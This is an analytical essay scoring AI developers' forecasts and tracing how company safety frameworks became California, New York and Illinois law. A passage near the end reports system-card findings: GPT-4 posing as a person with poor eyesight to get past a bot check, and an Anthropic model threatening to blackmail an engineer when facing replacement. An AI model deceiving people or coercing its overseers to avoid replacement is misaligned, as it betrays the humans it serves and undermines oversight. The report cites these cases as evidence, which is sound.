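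Readers could have predicted this from the post's own figures. The post estimated that hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, and it concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". But five more years of the trend would have multiplied the computation in the largest runs by about 205,000. Multiplying a hardware cost of $5 million by that factor gives about $1 trillion, the whole annual budget, for one training run. Even if chips had delivered 50% more computation per dollar each year, a run of the same length would have needed more than $130 billion of hardware by 2023. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), published two months later, argued that the trend could last at most three and a half to ten years, depending on how much people would spend.

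The post's practical advice has held up better than the number. OpenAI urged governments to prepare for much more capable systems and to give academics more money for research that was becoming expensive. That advice depended only on compute growing quickly, which it did.

### Which jobs, and how many

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated about 19,000 tasks from a government database of occupations. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without reducing quality. Tasks that a model could speed up by itself counted fully, and tasks that also needed new software counted half:

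exposure = share directly exposed + 0.5 × share exposed with extra software

Tasks that would be exposed only with new software count half as much as those directly exposed, so a job with ten equal tasks, two directly exposed and four exposed only with new software, has an exposure of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4. On this measure, 80 percent of American workers had jobs with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had jobs with at least half exposed.

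These figures are not predictions of job losses. Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish tasks that AI would take over from tasks it would help people do, and they explicitly declined to predict timing, so no event could show that 19 percent was right or wrong. GPT-4 produced some of the ratings. The researchers themselves and annotators who had worked on OpenAI's models produced the rest, and none of these people knew most of the occupations at first hand. But the scores also rank occupations, and if the ranking is informative, employment trends in highly rated jobs should eventually differ from those in other jobs.

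Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), using payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by the OpenAI team's exposure scores and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth and 6 percent overall, so there was no sign of widespread displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the more exposed occupations therefore fell 19 percent relative to the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), which is the study's headline gap. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

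The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to support their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap but don't claim to prove that AI caused it. Exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. It also shrinks when they control for education. Eloundou and colleagues found that graduates were more exposed to AI, so that control may remove either another cause of the gap or part of AI's effect. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that others have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks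 of that year, so AI probably can't explain the start of the decline.

Part of this evidence also comes from the developers. The exposure scores are from OpenAI's team, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude to separate automating uses from supporting ones. The reliance on developers' data is less of a worry because the pattern held with several other measures of exposure.

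The OpenAI ratings identified fairly well which jobs would change first, but they did not indicate that the change would affect young workers almost entirely.

In May 2025 Amodei went much further, telling Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The five years end in May 2030. The closest available measure is the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups, which fell by 11 percent in 43 months. To reach half its 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to fall by another 44 percent in the next 47 months, about four and a half times as fast. The gap with less exposed young workers is not widening faster either. It grew to 15 percent in the 32 months to July 2025 and by another 4 points in the next 11. The evidence to date is against the forecast, but better models could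 still change that, and Amodei said only that it "could" happen.

### Ninety percent of the code

In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public Council on Foreign Relations interview on 10 March 2025, Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He did not specify whose code he meant. Programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure, so he was not forecasting that their jobs would disappear.

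Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested the most generous reading of Amodei's forecast, that he meant Anthropic's own code. About seven months after he made it, Redwood estimated that AI was writing around half the lines staff added to the company's codebase, though a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams".

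Redwood interpreted the original wording as a probability of about 65 percent that AI would reach 90 percent within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. Redwood's own forecast was nine to fifteen months. Anthropic's figure for May 2026, fourteen months after the original forecast, was "more than 80 percent", which suggests that even Redwood's forecast was slightly early.

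Informal figures from Anthropic have been higher than the measured one. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, had put the company's share at "pretty much 100%". The Anthropic Institute's lower figure was for May 2026. Cherny may have counted differently, but outsiders should rely on the measured figure, as Redwood had already advised.

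Other companies were much further behind. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) covers more than 500 organisations that use the company's tools for measuring software teams. Developers at these organisations estimated that AI wrote 24 percent of their code in the last quarter of 2025, 34 percent in the next and 52 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Researchers who tried to detect AI-written code directly on GitHub found that the American share was already near 30 percent in late 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. The two methods measure different things, but neither comes near 90 percent in September 2025.

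Daring Fireball had saved the quotation for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged in March that AI might well be writing 90 percent of that day's lines of code. DX's data don't rule this out, because DX averages developers' estimates within each company, while a count of lines gives most weight to the developers who generate the most. AI also tends to write longer code. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) found that the median proposed change to a program grew from 44 lines to 72 in a year.

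The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much work it does. The GitHub researchers estimated that AI had raised programmers' productivity by only 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, when it was writing nearly a third of American code. In January 2026 Amodei made a more important prediction, that AI might handle most or all of software engineers' work within six to twelve months. The twelve months end in January 2027.

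### Powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic advised the White House on its AI Action Plan, which Dean Ball later helped draft. On its website, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI systems to "emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The forecast on the website was firmer and earlier than the one in the submission.

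Unlike most forecasters in the industry, Anthropic defined its term. It described powerful AI as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any interface available to a person working on a computer, work through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

By December 2026 AI had some of these properties. Agents routinely operate browsers and desktop software, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that models increasingly command robots in warehouses, factories and laboratories. Models have also solved mathematics problems that had defeated specialists for decades. Anthropic reported in June that one of its models could do software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, and it expected tasks lasting weeks to come within range in 2027. It also saw large gaps in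 Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, a skill that a Nobel-level scientist would need.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that such systems would be able to do "any remote work that humans do". The Remote Labor Index is a good test of this because it gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026. That is a very large improvement in thirteen months, but the best publicly available model still falls short on about three projects in five. Anthropic's forecast will probably fail on a strict reading in early 2027, though by less than most people would have expected in 2025.

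In March 2025, Amodei's personal forecast was less precise than his company's. He was 70 or 80 percent confident that models would be as capable as Nobel winners across many fields in two to four years. Because he gave a probability, anyone can score the forecast in March 2029. If we take his confidence as 75 percent, his Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong.

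The forecast date has since moved later. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote in June that powerful AI was likely if current trends continued for "a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he judged that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast made ten years ahead, but Anthropic made its late-2026 forecast less than two years ahead, and a forecast that short could hardly fail with so wide a margin.

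### Automated researchers

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company considered the first goal met. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction".

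The definition is lenient, because "under human direction" sets no limit on how much help people give. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. But the claim is credible, because OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of their own, and Anthropic had reported in June that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment.

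OpenAI's goal for 2028 is a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. The goal doesn't define how much less, so OpenAI could again decide for itself whether it had succeeded. The evaluators now working inside the company would be better judges, if their agreements cover the question.

### Insiders against outsiders

People at AI developers have usually predicted new capabilities too early, but many outsiders have predicted them much too late. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Their median probability was 2.3 percent, and specialists in AI gave 8.6 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025, so the Brier scores for these forecasts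 are 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

Researchers' forecasts have also changed sharply. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the same question had produced 2060. Outperforming people at every task is a higher bar than Anthropic's "powerful AI", so the dates are not directly comparable, but a thirteen-year revision in one year suggests that the earlier forecast contained little information.

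More recently, some well-informed outsiders have moved towards OpenAI's dates. In October 2025 the author of Redwood's analysis expected full automation of research engineering at the leading company around the start of 2032. The AI Futures Project is headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's non-criticism agreement. In 2025 it published a scenario called AI 2027, whose authors then moved their forecasts to later dates. In the project's timelines update of November 2026, they all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Before that update, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

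The outsiders' forecasts are only partly independent evidence for the insiders' view. The November revision was based mainly on an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, and such estimates depend on what the laboratories disclose. But the outsiders gave probabilities and could change their minds in public as evidence came in. On the narrow question of Anthropic's code, Redwood was also more accurate than Anthropic's chief executive.

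There is no sign that insiders are better at forecasting social effects. Knowing what a model can do in a test does not tell anyone how quickly an insurance company will reorganise its claims department. People at a developer also work with colleagues who adopt AI earlier and more thoroughly than almost anybody else. In spring 2026, AI wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code, compared with an average of 52 percent in DX's sample. Amodei may have accurately described his own company but not the wider economy.

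### Memory, wording and motive

People remember bold forecasts, so these seven are not a random sample and probably make AI developers look more reckless than they are. The list also omits successes. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 he and his colleagues had expected models to earn billions of dollars and help write code within five years. This came true, but he cited no written record from 2019, and a forecast first reported after the event does not count.

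People also misremember how forecasts were worded. Redwood points out that critics often quote Amodei as having expected AI to write essentially all code within a year, when he had added "may". In a podcast transcript from The Singju Post (2025), the interviewer repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs without its dates. A forecaster who uses words like "could" and "may" gets the attention that a prediction attracts but can later deny having made one. Stating a probability instead would prevent this.

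All the forecasts that have missed, or seem likely to, overestimated how fast AI would grow, how soon it would arrive or how many people it would affect. Commercial motives would produce this pattern, since the promise of rapid progress attracts investors and recruits. The 2018 post on compute ended with an invitation to apply for jobs at OpenAI. Redwood thinks Amodei has an incentive to suggest that progress is fast, but also notes that Anthropic's plans for reducing the risks of AI depend on people trusting what it says about them.

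Honest enthusiasm would produce the same pattern, and seven forecasts are too few to tell the two apart. The forecast about entry-level jobs is especially hard to classify. It may help Anthropic sell software to employers, but it also alarms voters and invites regulation, which a company thinking only of sales would presumably avoid. Exxon's scientists are a useful comparison because the company had no commercial reason to want high estimates of warming, so nobody suspected them of exaggerating to please it.

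Redwood recommended that Anthropic publish forecasts for the next three to twelve months, with clear rules for deciding whether they came true. It suggested measures such as which engineering tasks AI can do alone. Redwood also worried that criticism like its own would discourage executives from making specific predictions. That would be a loss, because a wrong forecast with a date is more useful to a regulator than a vague one that nobody can check.

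### Forecasts that companies can bring about

AI developers control much of what they forecast, whereas Exxon's scientists could not control how fast the planet warmed. Growth in compute depends on how much developers spend. Epoch AI (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. The share of code that AI writes also depends partly on management. DX lists company mandates to use AI among the reasons for the recent jump in that share, and Redwood noted that Anthropic's staff may use Claude heavily to learn about it. OpenAI's research intern was a target from the start, so meeting it is better evidence that OpenAI can carry out its plans than that it can predict events.

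The job forecasts could also come true because employers believe them. Employers who expect AI to do junior work soon may stop hiring juniors before it can. Payroll data would then show weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations, which is what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. They mention anticipation as one of the problems in comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not. Nobody has measured how much of the 19 percent gap comes from anticipation, but employers might act on a prominent executive's forecast, among other things.

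Developers can also prevent their forecasts from coming true. Amodei called in September for AI developers to improve their models more slowly, and Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. If OpenAI chose to slow down, it might miss its March 2028 date, and the miss would not be evidence that its forecasters had been wrong.

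## AI developers' policy research and the first AI safety laws

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a document on how it would test its models for dangerous abilities and what it would do if it found any. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish such a document, usually called a frontier safety framework, and to report on it. The idea became law in two years, while regulators mostly adopted the ideas of AT&T's economists after the company's monopoly had ended.

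### Voluntary promises

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It based the policy's graded safety levels on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Each level described abilities a model might have, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the precautions Anthropic would need before going further. If they were not ready, Anthropic would pause. ARC Evals, the nonprofit that became METR, had helped to develop the approach.

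OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, under which it would rate models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would stop developing any model still rated critical.

Governments took up the idea almost at once. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and it put "responsible capability scaling" on its list of good practices. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework, to say which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop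 or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Nobody could penalise a company for breaking these promises. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS that compares nine sets of rules and proposals, suggests that the text of the commitments probably came out of negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect their systems, and it allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the group working on technical measures. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained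 that the developers got their own workshops with the drafters. The final code still calls for outside evaluation of a model unless the model resembles one already judged safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. Industry objected that this went beyond the Act, and Meta refused to sign.

### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, went much further than the companies' own frameworks. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a large model, include a way to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee the rules.

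Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill only with changes, including removing penalties that applied before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted several of them. In August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate these risks and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Newsom vetoed the bill in September and asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend a better approach.

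The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, which Anthropic was also arguing for. Amodei called for a federal transparency standard in a newspaper article that month, and in July the company published a proposal addressed to legislators. Wiener then rewrote SB 53, a narrower bill he had introduced in January. The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

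The new law drew openly on company practice. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, contains the legislature's finding that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", though not all of them reported consistently. Developers must also publish a report on each new model, which can be a "system card or model card" containing the required information. Both kinds of document came from in-house researchers. Brundage's teams at OpenAI developed system cards, and Mitchell, Gebru and their colleagues developed model cards while Mitchell was at Google. The sponsors argued for the bill by pointing to this overlap, calling the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in a letter quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

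Legislators added several duties that went beyond publishing:

- A large developer must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
- It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- It must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally.
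- It must not punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

Industry opposition also led to substantial cuts to the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which the committee had earlier scheduled for 2030 to give a new auditing industry time to grow. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, while the revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. For a company right at the threshold, the largest possible fine for one violation fell from 10 percent of a year's revenue to 0.2 percent. Contractors lost whistleblower protection.

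Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the committee listed as a supporter. In August 2025 OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The enacted law has a much narrower provision, which covers only incident reporting and only federal rules at least as strict as California's.

### New York and Illinois

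New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, passed the legislature in June 2025 with stronger requirements than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to the California law. The amendments removed the audit requirement, which *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, blames on months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". They also removed whistleblower protections, although California had kept its own. New York still requires faster incident reports than California, within 72 hours.

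Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the bill as following the same template as the California and New York laws, with an annual independent audit as the main addition. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that New York kept a single audit for newly covered developers, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds nothing comparable to Illinois's audits in New York or California. SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

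The companies disagreed about the audits. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The trade groups NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also opposed the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and Dougherty notes that Anthropic had representatives at the signing. The bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against.

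An auditor in Illinois will check only whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, said a company could do everything it had promised and still release something dangerous. He would like outside evaluators to judge the risk itself.

All three laws share this weakness because they adopted a document that companies write for themselves. If one developer promises to hire outside testers before every release, another writes that it "may" ask for outside advice, and neither does so, only the first has broken the law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found several frameworks with wording like the second developer's, which nobody can usefully audit.

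Companies can also rewrite their safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, with California's SB 53 already in force, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it lacked the necessary precautions. SB 53 requires a company that makes a material change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the company doesn't need anyone's permission.

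### Who counts as a frontier developer

These laws also depend on the idea, rooted in company research, that regulators can identify the riskiest models by the compute used to train them. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Estimates that Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in 2018 had made compute a familiar measure of progress.

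In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*. Several of them, including Brundage, worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Another, Anton Korinek, is now at the Anthropic Institute. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and possibly licences for the most capable models. An appendix on how to define those models gave 10²⁶ operations as an example threshold.

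President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. The match with the paper suggests influence, but its co-authors were not the only people discussing the number, and the public record does not show who chose it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the EU had written a lower threshold, 10²⁵, into the AI Act, and Wiener had used 10²⁶ in SB 1047. CSIS calls Biden's order the reference point for most later state bills.

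Girish Sastry of OpenAI and 18 others published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2024, too late to have inspired the order. They explained that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because large clusters of chips are easy to detect, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, chips can be counted, and very few companies make them. They also warned that controls on compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

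In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI's estimates put only three models above the training compute threshold of 10²⁶, two by xAI and one by OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Anthropic had no model among the three, but it has published a framework to comply with California's law.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below California's threshold. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. SB 53 originally let the attorney general adjust the definition, but after industry objections, the state's Department of Technology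 can only recommend changes to the legislature each year.

Critics of these papers suspected that large companies wanted rules that would keep out competitors. Licensing could do that, and OpenAI called for licences in 2023. But the threshold adopted in the statutes exempts almost everybody except the leading developers, who therefore bear nearly all the cost of rules their own staff helped to design.

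### Lobbying alongside research

The companies' lobbyists sometimes asked for less than their researchers had proposed. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems as automatically high-risk under the AI Act. OpenAI argued in a paper it sent them in 2022 that GPT-3 was not itself high-risk but could be put to high-risk uses. The European Parliament's version of the Act followed this approach, though it also placed separate duties on the models' developers. OpenAI's executives were publicly calling for regulation during the same months.

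AI developers' spending on federal lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Much larger sums go to political committees. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

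OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group speaks for it, that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that its co-founder Brockman had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. This resembles the disclaimer on a research paper, but a donation like Brockman's buys advertising even if no one agrees with him, while a staff economist's paper has to persuade its readers.

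Leading the Future chose Bores, who had written the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. By June 2026 OpenAI was praising the act and citing it as part of the foundation for a federal law. The company's position remained consistent with its statement, but one of its leaders was paying to defeat Bores.

Companies can also let their trade associations oppose bills for them. Google, Amazon and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed the Illinois bill and would not accept SB 53 without amendments. The companies' published frameworks do not show this opposition.

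### What the companies proposed in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for a federal law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes "reverse federalism," in which states work out a common set of rules and Congress then adopts it for the whole country. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days later.

| | State laws | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
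|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | The most capable models, with no figure given | Over 10²⁵ operations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year spent on AI research |
| Outside checks | Annual audit in Illinois from 2028 | Annual audit, and a federal test before release | Independent evaluator reviews the developer's risk reports |
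| Power to stop a release | None | None | Offered as an option, with court review |
| Fines | Up to $1 million for a first violation | No figure given | Would rise with global revenue and repeated violations |
| Effect on state law | – | Would replace state rules on the same risks | Would replace them only where a federal law is at least as strong as the framework |

OpenAI's blueprint goes beyond the state laws by requiring a test at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. Khan worries more that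 Congress could cancel state laws in a day, while the methods for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control do not exist yet. This might leave no working rules at either level for some years.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) gave OpenAI's view of what states should do in the meantime. Lehane listed published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the essential elements and warned against "policy creep" beyond them. The list omitted whistleblower protection, which OpenAI's federal blueprint includes.

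Anthropic's framework is stricter on most points, and its lower compute threshold would cover more models. It also resembles Anthropic's existing practice of publishing risk reports that METR reviews, so complying with such a rule would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Anthropic recommends the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, a law that was itself modelled partly on company frameworks.

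Amodei wrote that government should block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, as it does with aircraft. Anthropic's framework is less firm, presenting this as one of several possible approaches and suggesting that policymakers might start with something lighter. Amodei also explained why Anthropic had asked for so little before. He argued that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them, and that transparency would produce the evidence for better laws later. This argument is reasonable, but it also suited a company that was growing fast under light rules.

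Both companies have made proposals about the economy too. OpenAI's April paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, suggested a public wealth fund, welfare programmes that respond quickly and faster expansion of the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). It also discussed changes to taxes and working hours. Critics quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’* (2026) saw the paper as cover for avoiding regulation. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* advised readers to be wary of the company's self-interest but judged the paper more comprehensive than anything governments had produced. OpenAI called the paper a starting point and received more than 400 responses.

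In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) tied its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, government would expand savings accounts for every American and subsidise training. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment insurance, and Anthropic would support rules to slow the replacement of workers, provided they applied to every firm. For higher rates, Anthropic discussed basic income and new taxes. Alongside Amodei's essay, the company promised $200 million for research on such policies and $150 million for a fellowship programme.

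The Anthropic Institute's later model of the economy shows a problem with this trigger. In its middle scenario, labour's share of income falls by about four points while unemployment stays below 5 percent, so the country would remain in the mildest tier despite a large shift of income to owners of capital. Anthropic does also advise governments to watch wages and labour's share. It wants the savings accounts to be able to hold shares in AI companies, which would spread the gains. But this would also create new buyers for those shares and give millions of voters a reason to want their price to rise, at a time when Anthropic was preparing to sell its own.

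These economic proposals have so far led to grants and discussion but no laws. Safety frameworks were easier to turn into law because companies had already written them, and legislators could require them without raising a tax or creating an agency.

### Is this regulatory capture?

In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues published *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would leave the United States with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. They were asked how companies exert that influence, and these were the most common answers:

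| Channel | Experts who named it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Deference to the companies' status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interviews show what informed people believed, not how often each channel worked. But the history of the state laws is fairly consistent with the channels at the top of the list. Company researchers helped establish developer-written frameworks as the form regulation would take, and trade groups then lobbied to remove audits and reduce fines.

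CSIS reached a similar conclusion by comparing the texts. It found that the strictest state bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. It attributes this to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and advocacy groups took part in every negotiation from 2023 to 2025. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then worked on the European code, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on both that code and the California report. On this account, no single party was in control, though only the companies could decide what evidence the others saw.

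A law's resemblance to industry practice does not prove capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that a critic must show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately brought this about. The removal of audits from SB 53 meets the last two conditions, because the legislature's staff recorded that the change answered opponents' concerns. The first is harder to establish, because there were hardly any qualified auditors in 2025 and a reasonable legislator might have decided to wait. The cut in fines is more difficult to defend on public grounds, since a penalty of 0.2 percent of revenue is unlikely to deter a company from breaking its promises.

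The companies' best reply is that they knew things nobody else did and published some of them. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained why California needed a law, it cited unflattering test results from the developers' own system cards. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight to get help with a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. In another, an Anthropic model that faced replacement threatened to blackmail an engineer.

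Anthropic and OpenAI also supported the Illinois audits, which much of their industry opposed. That is evidence against simple regulatory capture, but a company can support a modest rule partly to head off a harsher one, or to get a single national standard, which OpenAI has openly said it wants. Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53 because it already did most of what the law required. Its 2026 framework is better evidence of good faith, since a government able to block releases could hurt Anthropic badly.

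The federal government soon showed that it could restrict AI models without any of these proposals. On 12 June 2026, two days after Anthropic published the framework, the government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from the company's Mythos and Fable models. It also asked OpenAI to delay a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Officials had apparently decided for themselves that the models were dangerous enough to restrict, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry had captured the government. But they acted without the published criteria and court review that Anthropic had recommended.

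Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government and independent money for outside researchers. Khan makes a similar point about Congress, which would otherwise be ratifying the companies' proposals. CAISI now has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify private assessors for much of the continuing work, while Anthropic thinks a government agency should ideally be able to do all of it. Khan thinks a government team could be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine.
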